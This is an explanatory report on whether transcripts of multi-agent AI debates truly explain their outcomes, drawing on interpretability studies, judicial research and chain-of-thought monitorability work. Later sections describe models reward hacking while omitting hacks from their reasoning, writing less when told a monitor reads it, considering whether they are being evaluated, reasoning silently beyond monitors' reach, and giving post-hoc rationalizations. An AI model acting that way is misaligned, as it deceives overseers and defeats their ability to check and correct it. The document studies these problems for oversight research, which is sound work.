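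Debates can reach the right answer despite mistakes, so finding a mistake in the transcript isn't enough to explain a failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Groups kept a wrong view of the problem despite correction in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones. Persistent misunderstandings are therefore a more likely cause of failure than reasoning errors, but only a rerun can show whether one caused a particular failure.

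The labels may also be wrong, because they usually record someone's judgment about which step was decisive. Canale and Soulis cite research by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step matched the labels in existing tests 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where a replay had confirmed the decisive step, the same method did little better than chance.

Canale and Soulis therefore scored diagnoses by whether they worked. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs in which a single agent handled refunds, recalls or damaged stock for a simulated retailer. Each model chose one step and a replacement action for it. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. When the researchers made a strong model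 intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

These scores measure whether a model can repair a failure, which isn't quite the same as explaining it. Suppose all three agents in the party-venue problem overlook the food and agree on 8. A message about the food, inserted at almost any point, would probably lead the agents to the right answer. *ReCast*'s rule would then attribute the failure to the first agent to speak, although the other two made the same mistake independently. The repair would show that the missing fact mattered, but not why all three agents overlooked it.

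## Reading the agents' internal states

When an agent switches to its peers' answer, its private answers only partly show whether it has accepted that answer or is just repeating it. If the model's weights are public, researchers can instead examine the numbers it computes before it writes anything.

### Turning activations into words

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which it updates in a few dozen stages of calculation called *layers*. The numbers at any layer are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine which token it writes next.

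A *lens* translates the activations of an earlier layer into words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the final table early, as if the remaining layers did not exist. It often produces nonsense in early layers, because different layers can represent the same information differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. For activations *h* and the model's final table *W*,

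lens(*h*) = softmax( *W* · norm( *J h* ) )

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that these activations tend, on average, to make the model write, either now or later.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the pattern affected the answer. The lens reading alone could not have established that.

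The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it works best in the middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, puts the most informative range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and readings from later layers mostly show the word the model is about to write.

### Agents that gave in to a false majority

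*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used this lens on agents that yielded to their peers. The agents answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. An agent has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid, but nobody in the discussion mentions Spain. Ni and Zou call this unstated middle step the *bridge*.

The agent first answered alone, and only agents that answered correctly continued. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. A moderator asked the agent to complete the statement again, and the researchers read its activations just before the first word of its new answer. They had fixed the layers and hypotheses in advance, using a separate set of facts.

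For each agent that gave in, they checked whether the original bridge was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then ran the same check on a control, the bridge of an unrelated fact, and subtracted that result from the first. A score of 1 would mean that the original bridge was always in the top 100 and the control never was.

| Agents' model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score, earlier answer hidden |
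|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the premise of their original answer. The highest score comes from only 54 agents, and all the scores depend on the cutoff. Counting only the top 10 tokens lowers the score to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others, so the premise was usually represented only weakly. The logit lens scored no higher than 0.06 on the same agents, but without a cutoff it also ranked the original bridge above the control, so these scores overstate the Jacobian lens's advantage.

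An agent's earlier answer normally stays in its prompt, so an agent that wrote "Madrid" could have worked back from it to Spain. To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. The bridge was then readable in all four models, including Llama, so an agent can compute it from the question alone.

Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it also made it far more likely to give in. Someone comparing the transcripts of two debates would therefore need to know whether the agents could see their earlier answers.

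A high bridge score may not mean that agents are holding on to an earlier view, since they might work out the bridge afresh whenever they read the question. Another test by Ni and Zou makes this less likely, because agents evidently don't always compute the bridge. When a coordinator told agents what to state regardless of their own view, the bridge score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered alone. The same test shows that a low score is weak evidence that an agent has changed its mind, since these agents scored low even though nobody had tried to persuade them.

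### A failed check on a known answer

Ni and Zou had first tried a more direct method, reading an agent's own answer to a multiple-choice question from its internal states while it stated its peers' answer. The original letter still ranked first in only about 6% of the agents that gave in. This result could have been mistaken for evidence that the majority had sincerely persuaded nearly all of them.

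But the method failed a test on known disagreements. A coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer, so the researchers knew that the stated and preferred letters differed. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because it missed every known disagreement, it can't show that agents agree, so Ni and Zou turned to the unstated premise.

### Why a represented premise is not yet a belief or a cause

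The lens shows that the word "Spain" is active, which is less than a belief that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something closer to an internal mark that a sentence is true, which the model uses to decide what to write. They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** it distinguishes true claims from false ones on subjects the model knows about.
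- **Coherence:** it treats related claims consistently, such as a sentence and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model's output depends on it.

A bridge score doesn't establish any of these. Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the two Qwen models and Gemma. So on average both the original country and a rival one were active, and an agent is unlikely to have believed that the church was in both. Ni and Zou write that their reading "does not show that the agent believes it".

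Ni and Zou did test whether the premise could affect the answer. In agents that had given in, they strengthened the pattern for the original bridge and checked whether the original answer became the most likely one. This happened in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, versus 8% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Strengthening the original bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Strengthening the answer's own pattern worked in all four models (66% to 98%), so the technique itself was sound. They picked the best strength after seeing the results, so even the Qwen figures are somewhat inflated.

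Success in this test shows that the agent could still infer Madrid from Spain, but not that the premise, at its natural strength, influenced anything the agent wrote. A more direct test would remove the pattern for Spain from agents that had resisted their peers and check whether they then gave in. The failure in Gemma is also inconclusive, because changing one layer at one position may miss how that model uses the premise.

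Ordinary debates provide less evidence. When copies of each model debated freely, only Llama had enough agents to analyze that abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one. Those 29 agents had a bridge score of 0.20. The researchers also took a vote on the answers that ranked highest inside each agent. In the first round of debate, this vote was no more accurate than a vote on the stated answers for any of the four models.

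### Internal signs of agreement and lying

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model instructions that favored opposite choices on a subjective decision, and had them discuss it for ten rounds. They trained a simple classifier to detect from an agent's activations whether that agent's stated choice matched its partner's.

Within a single conversation, the internal measure was too erratic to be useful. It reversed direction in 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and the questions, while the agents' stated choices seldom changed. Averaged over many conversations, it generally rose with stated agreement. A researcher could use it to compare two debate formats, but not to tell whether a particular agent's statements reflected its internal state.

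The averages also suggest that agents state agreement before their activations fully reflect it. After an agent switched to its partner's side, its activations still differed from those of agents that had agreed from the start, and the difference shrank over the next three turns. This may mean that agents comply before they accept their partner's position. But the prompt of an agent that has just switched also contains several turns of its own arguments for its original side, which could produce the same difference.

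Lie detectors have a related weakness. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to conceal something, such as knowing the user's gender. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where guessing would score 0.50. A judge that read the models' private written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

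### Blocking attention to peers' messages

Researchers can also trace how a peer's message reaches an agent's answer. In most language models, information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through *attention*, a calculation that determines how much each token draws on those before it. Batra and colleagues, whose reruns showed that many agents are ready to change their answer before they write any reasoning, also blocked attention to the messages of disagreeing peers. They did this for every token after those messages, in every layer where that was possible.

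They again used *m*, the agent's leaning toward the peer's answer, and compared blocking a message with replacing it by neutral text:

share removed = [ *m*(normal) − *m*(blocked) ] / [ *m*(normal) − *m*(neutral text) ]

If *m* is 2 with the message, 0 with neutral text and 0.4 with the message blocked, the share removed is 1.6/2, or 80%.

| Agents' model | Layers where blocking is possible | Peer influence removed |
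|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 32 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 132% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 of 42 | 117% |

Figures above 100% mean that blocking shifted the agent further than neutral text did, and Batra and colleagues interpret them as removal of all the influence. In Qwen3.5-9B, about a fifth of the influence remained after blocking. The other 24 layers of that model are recurrent, so they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens individually. Blocking attention can't remove a message from that summary, which may explain the remaining influence. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not disable the recurrent layers. A separate experiment supports it by showing that information about a message's sender stayed at its original place in the text through more of Qwen's layers than of Llama's.

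An audit that inspects only attention would therefore underestimate peer influence in a model like Qwen3.5-9B, and could wrongly attribute the remaining fifth to the agent's own reconsideration. Even in the other two models, an auditor would have to inspect the tokens between the messages and the answer, because most of the influence had already passed into them before the agent answered. Blocking attention only from the point where the agent gives its answer removed no more than about 30% of the influence, and blocking it there in a single layer removed almost none.

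Information can also be present in a model without affecting its decision much. Batra and colleagues could usually tell from Qwen's activations whether the prompt described a peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, yet that description moved *m* by only 0.08, compared with 0.56 for the peer's track record. Classifiers can succeed for the wrong reason. Some that the researchers trained on shuffled labels still separated moral questions from factual ones almost perfectly, because the activations differ by topic anyway. An auditor should therefore compare any classifier with one trained on shuffled labels.

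Blocking a whole message shows the route by which it acted, but not which argument or cue in it mattered.

### Output probabilities as a cheaper signal

Some commercial services report how probable each token was when the model wrote it. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these probabilities reveal the quality of an agent's reasoning. One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for the strengths of a student essay, another criticized it, and a third assigned a score. GPT-5-mini then graded the first two agents' reasoning on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited the essay. GPT-5-mini also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence.

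The researchers summarized the probabilities in many ways, such as averaging them over the whole response or taking their range over the first three tokens, and compared each summary with the grades.

| Measure | Supporting agent | Critical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the grades | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| Chance of ranking a failed response as more suspect than a sound one | 80.4% | 63.4% |

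The signal was moderately useful for the supporting agent and weak for the critic. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests a reason. The supporting agent's worst failures often involved invented evidence, which tends to contain improbable words. The critic mostly broke procedural rules, such as by discussing the placeholders that replaced names in the essays.

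These figures are probably too high, because each is based on whichever summary worked best, and the best one differed between the two sets of essays. The grades also varied little. The judge gave 93.1% of responses the top mark for citing the essay. The researchers planned similar tests on mathematics and factual questions, but their results cover only essay scoring.

*The Confident Liar* doesn't test whether agents lie or whether their stated reasons caused the outcome. A fluent rationalization can consist of probable words and receive high grades. The explanations in the nurse-hiring experiment, which mentioned skills and never gender, might have done well on both measures. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities and the grades may both reflect post-hoc rationalization. Output probabilities are more informative when a researcher changes something and measures how the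 probability of the answer changes, as Batra and colleagues did with *m*.

### The access each method needs

| Method | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | A service that returns the probability of each token |
| Lens reading | Activations from the relevant layers, and the model's weights to construct the lens |
| Classifier for agreement or lying | Activations, and examples with known labels |
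| Strengthening or swapping a pattern | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
| Attention blocking | The ability to change the calculation inside every attention layer |

Everything below the first row normally requires either public model weights or the developer's cooperation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist giving outsiders such access because it could expose trade secrets and private information. Batra and colleagues therefore used open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the largest model in *Silent Dissent* has 27 billion. The lens also works on larger commercial models. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, but outsiders can't repeat that analysis.

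It is unclear how far results from small models apply to the strongest ones. The four models in *Silent Dissent* already differed greatly in how often they gave in and how much of the premise remained. Larger models may be easier to read in some respects. Cooney and colleagues tested models with up to a trillion parameters and found that detectors of instructed lies worked better on the more capable ones.

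Partial access might be enough for some audits. When Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open models, most of the benefit of internal access came from the single layer nearest the output. Ni and Zou could also read the bridge near the output of Qwen3.6-27B, with a score of 0.73 at layer 62 of 64, where the simple logit lens did almost as well. A developer could perhaps share one late layer without exposing the whole model, although this may not work for other models or questions.

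Even with full access, a researcher has to know what to look for. Ni and Zou could search for "Spain" because the question determined the missing step. They could use only facts that each model already knew, which made up between 3% and 9% of their collection. A discussion about whom to hire has no single missing word to search for, and the deciding factor may be one that nobody thought to check.

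## What happens when reasons are required, delegated or graded

Legal scholars expect the duty to give reasons to improve judges' decisions as well as explain them. According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, writing should make judges think more carefully, and having to answer for the text should keep them closer to the law. If this works, opinions also become more faithful, because biases that the opinions would have left out no longer affect the decisions. But pressure on what people write may change the text without changing how they decide. Developers of AI agents face both possibilities when they decide who must give reasons, when, and whether training will reward or penalize what the agents write.

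### Writing reasons before deciding

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports three experiments with serving Chinese judges. The first included material that made judges dislike a defendant. Some judges had to write down their reasons before deciding, while others decided straight away. Dislike had significantly less influence on the judges who wrote first.

In the second experiment, a compulsory pause before the decision reduced the bias about as much as writing did. Writing may therefore help mainly because it takes time. It could also help through a separate effect, such as making a judge notice that the legal grounds are weak, and the similar results could be a coincidence. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare judges who write with judges who wait equally long.

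Suppose dislike changes the decisions of 30 in 100 judges when they decide immediately and 10 in 100 when they write their opinions first, and none of them mentions it. Writing first makes the average opinion more faithful, because 10 opinions rather than 30 omit a real cause of the decision, but a reader still can't tell which 10. Judges who write first can still reach a biased result, since Liu and Li found that judges adapt their reading of the law and the facts to suit it.

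In the war crimes appeal, judges chose the outcome before they typed their reasons. Liu's first experiment suggests that writing the reasons first might have narrowed the gap between the two defendants.

Requiring an agent to write its reasons before its answer doesn't guarantee that the reasons influence the answer, because the agent can settle on an answer before it writes anything, as Batra and colleagues' forced answers suggest. A developer could check for influence by planting a factor, such as an applicant's gender, and comparing its effect when agents reason first with its effect when they answer first.

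### Restricting which reasons count

The type of reason a decision-maker has to give may matter too. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules in four short cases. In one, they had to decide whether leaving out plastic dispensers of drinking water counted as littering. Some read that the water was for hikers, and others that it was for drug smugglers. Katz also randomly assigned participants to follow the plain meaning of the text, the drafter's probable intention, or the most reasonable policy.

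Sympathy affected the laypeople's decisions in all four cases and the practitioners' in two. It affected practitioners even when their written reasons didn't mention the facts that had been varied. In both groups, sympathy had significantly less influence on participants who had to follow the plain meaning.

Katz measured how clear and how predictable the answers were, and neither accounted for the difference, so it does not seem to arise because the text gave a clearer answer. The alternatives to the text may have been unusually open. Participants received no legislative history or evidence about policy, so anyone told to follow the drafter's intention had to guess it, which left room for sympathy. Real judges with extensive records of legislative debates might be less free.

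A panel of agents told to judge job applicants only on the listed qualifications might actually ignore gender, or it might keep choosing as before but mention only the qualifications. The transcript would look the same in both cases.

Katz and Zamir studied what they call hard cases, in which a formal rule conflicts with fairness. For example, an applicant might miss a deadline by a day because of an emergency operation. In four preregistered experiments, they tested whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from the rule. They also tested whether a precedent from a hard case influences a later easy case, or one from an easy case influences a later hard case, and how giving reasons changes this influence.

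If having to give reasons makes people follow the rule more often, the reasons they give may not fully explain their decisions. A judge might reject the late application because the rule is easier to defend in writing. The opinion would cite the rule, but the rule would have determined the result only because the judge had to write an opinion. Under the causal test, the opinion would correctly name one cause and omit another. This omission seems less serious than hidden dislike, because a reader could still use the rule to predict the next decision as long as judges had to keep explaining themselves.

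### Delegating the reasons

In Liu's third experiment, judges delegated the writing of reasons, much as judges often leave the drafting of opinions to law clerks, and this reinforced the bias.

A likely explanation is that delegation removes a check. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they reached a result but found they could not justify it in writing. A judge who delegates the writing to a clerk is less likely to discover this problem. The clerk might notice it, but the clerk's task is to defend the result.

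A summarizing agent occupies roughly the clerk's position, so delegation might make group decisions by AI agents more biased as well. But this is an analogy from Liu's study of people, and it depends on two conditions that many multi-agent systems don't meet. First, the voters have to know that someone else will write the reasons, as judges do, and an agent has this information only if its instructions mention the summarizer. Second, delegation has to replace the voters' own reasoning. In the protocol that Wynn and colleagues formalize, each agent explains itself in every round, like a judge who writes an opinion and then has a clerk combine it with others. The analogy fits better where agents only vote and a separate agent writes the explanation.

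A developer could test the analogy by telling half the panels that they will write the group's explanation and the other half that another agent will. If a planted factor affected the second half's decisions more, delegation would have increased the bias. This test would only measure bias in the decisions, so the developer would still have to check whether the explanations were faithful.

The report can also give the wrong reasons when the vote was unbiased. A clerk can ask the judge what mattered, but a summarizing agent usually has only the messages. If an instruction the agent never saw drove the vote, the agent is likely to cite the most convincing argument in the transcript instead. Its summary would then be a post-hoc rationalization of the decision, even if it described the discussion accurately.

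### Deliberating for the record

Records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, allow a rare comparison of how one committee talks in private and for publication. No court provides similar records. Staff taped the committee's meetings to help write the minutes, and members generally believed the tapes were then erased. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve disclosed that it had kept transcripts and agreed to publish them after about five years. Scholars therefore have verbatim records of meetings from before and after members began to expect publication.

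*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) compares the two periods. Economic theory predicts that members who expect outsiders to read their words will prepare more thoroughly (*discipline*) and avoid remarks that could look foolish or out of line (*conformity*).

Publication affected every member at once, and other things also changed after 1993, so a simple comparison of before and after would be weak evidence. Hansen and colleagues reasoned that publicity should matter most to members with less experience, who still had reputations to make. They therefore estimated

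effect of publicity = (change among less experienced members) − (change among more experienced members)

If new members went from ten interjections a meeting to six, for example, and veterans from ten to nine, the estimate would be −4 − (−1), or −3. Subtracting the veterans' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, including any shared effect of publicity, so the method measures only the additional effect on less experienced members.

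Hansen and colleagues used software that sorts words into topics and found evidence of both discipline and conformity. Less experienced members covered more topics and cited more data when they discussed the economy, but they took less part in the back-and-forth. Judging by how much members influenced what their colleagues later talked about, discipline seemed to have the larger effect.

On that measure, publicity made the committee's discussions more useful, but it may also have made them harder to use as an explanation of its decisions. A prepared statement full of data is good evidence of what a member wanted to put on record, while an interruption or a question is more likely to show one member changing another's mind. The later transcripts would therefore contain better arguments but perhaps fewer signs of which ones mattered. Influencing which topics a colleague discusses is also a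 weaker effect than influencing how they vote.

AI models can also react to being observed. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on recent tests of leading models, describes OpenAI's finding that agents wrote markedly less reasoning once told that a monitoring program was reading it. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought (the text a model writes before it answers) that the evaluator was reading it.

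All these tests involved single models. Agents in a group already have an audience, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found that what an agent says it has decided can depend on who will read it. People who review the transcript are a second audience. Telling agents about these reviewers may make their messages shorter, more careful, or both. A developer could measure the effect by telling the agents in a random half of the discussions.

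### Scoring the written reasoning

Training can affect a model's written reasons more strongly than an audience can, because it changes the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Models often learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

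If the scoring also covers the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to leave a shortcut out of the text and still take it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis of this kind of training from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common;
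- words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning;
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of hacks grew as fast as the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

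| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, but mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. The model had probably begun to mention many hacks more briefly or in different words. Nearly two thirds of hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so it was still a useful guide, though less reliable than before.

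In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often after the scoring program could no longer see the reasoning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline, although we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Training could make transcripts less faithful in the same way. Suppose a developer penalizes agents during training for saying that they are switching because everyone else disagrees. The agents might learn to resist the majority, or they might keep switching and cite the majority's strongest argument instead. In the second case, training would have replaced accurate reports of conformity with post-hoc rationalizations, and the transcripts would look more reasonable than before. Google's experiment gives developers a reason to score outcomes separately from messages, but it used one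 model and private reasoning, so it doesn't show how often this happens among agents in discussion.

### Rewarding informative reasons

Training can also push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is *mutual information*. For reasoning *R* and output *Y* on a given question, it is

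*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If a model answers the party-venue question with 10 half the time and 8 half the time, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always lets a reader predict the answer removes all of it and scores 1. Reasoning that would fit either answer equally well scores 0.

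This reward needs no monitor and no examples labeled good or bad, so it doesn't directly teach a model to write whatever satisfies a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful to monitors, in one case by training against a monitor. The reasoning became more useful to monitors in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

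The results are encouraging for predicting what a model will do, but an explanation can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. In the nurse-hiring experiment, an explanation that praised the chosen candidate's skills would predict the choice perfectly and score well, even though gender drove the choice. The increase in relevance is closer to what faithfulness requires. To show that the method produces faithful reasons, researchers would need to run a planted-factor test on models trained this way.

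### Do hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down?

One of the main arguments for trusting written reasoning is that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps must have contributed to the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the ability to monitor such text a promising but possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety.

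The argument rests on how standard language models calculate. A model produces each token by passing its activations through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row when each step needs the result of the one before. Once it writes a result down, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step takes at least two. It can then take at most 30 such steps without writing. A dangerous plan that takes 300 of these steps to work out would need at least ten passes, with intermediate results written in between, where a monitor might catch them.

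The argument has always depended on how much a model can do before it has to write, and in 2026 that amount grew quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. As 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

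OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when their initial training gives them lower *perplexity*, or more accurate text prediction. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. It also notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped* model, which runs its activations through the same layers several times. If the 60-layer model looped four times, it could take 120 steps before writing anything. Because better text prediction is a basic goal of training, developers are unlikely to avoid the trend toward better reasoning without writing unless they try to.

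A second assumption is that a model that has to write can't easily choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little such control. Cheng later pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, had more control than any current model. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase this control.

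AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. So the argument from difficulty still holds, but for fewer tasks than before, and the number will keep shrinking if the trend continues.

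The need to write out difficult calculations gives little reason to trust transcripts of group decisions, because the influences that most often distort those decisions require almost no calculation. A model could prefer one candidate's gender or give in to a majority without writing a word about it. Even on a hard problem, a model might have to write out its calculation but not the reason it favored a particular answer. Chen and colleagues' reasoning models were less likely to disclose that they had used a hint when the questions were harder.

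Agents debating in text can't read each other's unwritten reasoning, so a fact that only one agent knows can influence the others only through a message. A lone model doesn't face this limit. If one agent on a loan panel has seen the applicant's tax return and the other two change their votes because of what it contains, something in the transcript must have conveyed that information. The messages could still disguise it, for instance by calling the applicant risky without saying why.

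This limit offers much less protection when all the agents run on the same model and have the same information, as they do in many debates. Each agent could reach the answer silently on its own, and the messages would add nothing to the decision. This would be easier for more capable models. The 2026 studies tested models one at a time, so they don't show how much of a group's reasoning already happens outside its transcript.

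## How to test whether a particular transcript explains its outcome

Suppose a bank uses a panel of three AI agents, all copies of one model, to approve or reject loans. Each agent reads the application, votes and explains its vote. It then reads the other agents' explanations, votes again and gives new reasons. The majority in the second vote decides the outcome, and the bank keeps the transcript as its explanation. An auditor who can rerun the panel could test that explanation by following the steps below in order. All figures for this panel are invented.

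### Turning the claim into a prediction

In one case, agents G and H both mention that a loan applicant missed a payment. G votes to reject the loan, and H, who considers the missed payment minor, votes to approve it. J first votes to approve, then switches to reject and cites the missed payment. The panel rejects the loan two to one. A reader might draw any of three claims from this transcript, and each predicts something different.

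| Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|
| J rejected the loan because of the missed payment | J usually approves if nobody missed a payment, and doesn't change its vote when details it never cited change |
| G's message changed J's vote | J usually keeps its first vote if it doesn't read G's message |
| The panel decides on applicants' finances | Outcomes change when the finances change, and not when anything else does |

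The auditor can test the claims about J and G by rerunning this one case, but needs many applications to test the claim about the panel. Before starting, the auditor should write down what counts as mentioning a factor and how small an effect must be for the bank to ignore it, so that the results don't influence either choice.

### Recording what the agents saw and answered

Rerunning a deliberation requires more than its messages. *TRACE*, a tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), logs the system prompt, the full text assembled before each model call and the request sent to the provider. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may refer to different models. The agent cannot see the logger, which is useful if visible logging changes what agents write. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds the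 stopping rule and the program that extracts answers from the agents' text to the list of things to record.

The auditor keeps each agent's first vote as its initial answer, then asks for a private vote after the discussion. Private and public answers can differ even without social pressure. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, privately polled three copies of gpt-oss-120b on olympiad mathematics problems, then had the most confident copy write a public message. That copy's private and public answers differed in 20.4% of 9,436 cases, although no peer had posted anything between the poll and the message. The poll and the message used different prompts and formats, which may explain much of the gap. The auditor can measure the baseline difference on the loan panel by asking for both a private and a public vote before the agents read one another's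 messages.

### Comparing with agents that reconsider alone

Suppose the auditor runs a no-peer control on 200 applications, with three agents voting on each, which gives 600 pairs of an agent and an application. The first votes split two to one on 80 applications, so the agent starts in the minority in 80 of the pairs.

| Agent's position after the first vote | Agents | Changed vote after reading peers | Changed vote alone |
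|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted two to one | 80 | 60 | 24 |
| In the majority or unanimous | 520 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 600 | 80 | 84 |

Reading their peers made outvoted agents much more likely to switch and all other agents much less likely to. These effects nearly cancel, so the totals are almost equal, and an auditor who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the peers had no influence.

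Real panels can behave similarly. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that when seven models judged the same material and then debated, 260 of 270 verdict changes were toward the majority view among the judge's peers. Most of that amount of change also occurred when the models took a second look without peers, so the peers mainly determined the direction of the changes.

### Varying a hidden factor

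Next, the auditor plants a factor that shouldn't matter, such as grammatical mistakes in the applicant's covering letter. Chance decides which 200 applications have a fluent letter and which 200 have one with mistakes. The panel approves 62% of the first group (124) and 47% of the second (94), a difference of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is

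√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about 5 to 25 points. If the letter had no effect, a difference this large would appear in about one experiment in 400. The agents mention the quality of the writing in 12 of the 400 cases, or 3%.

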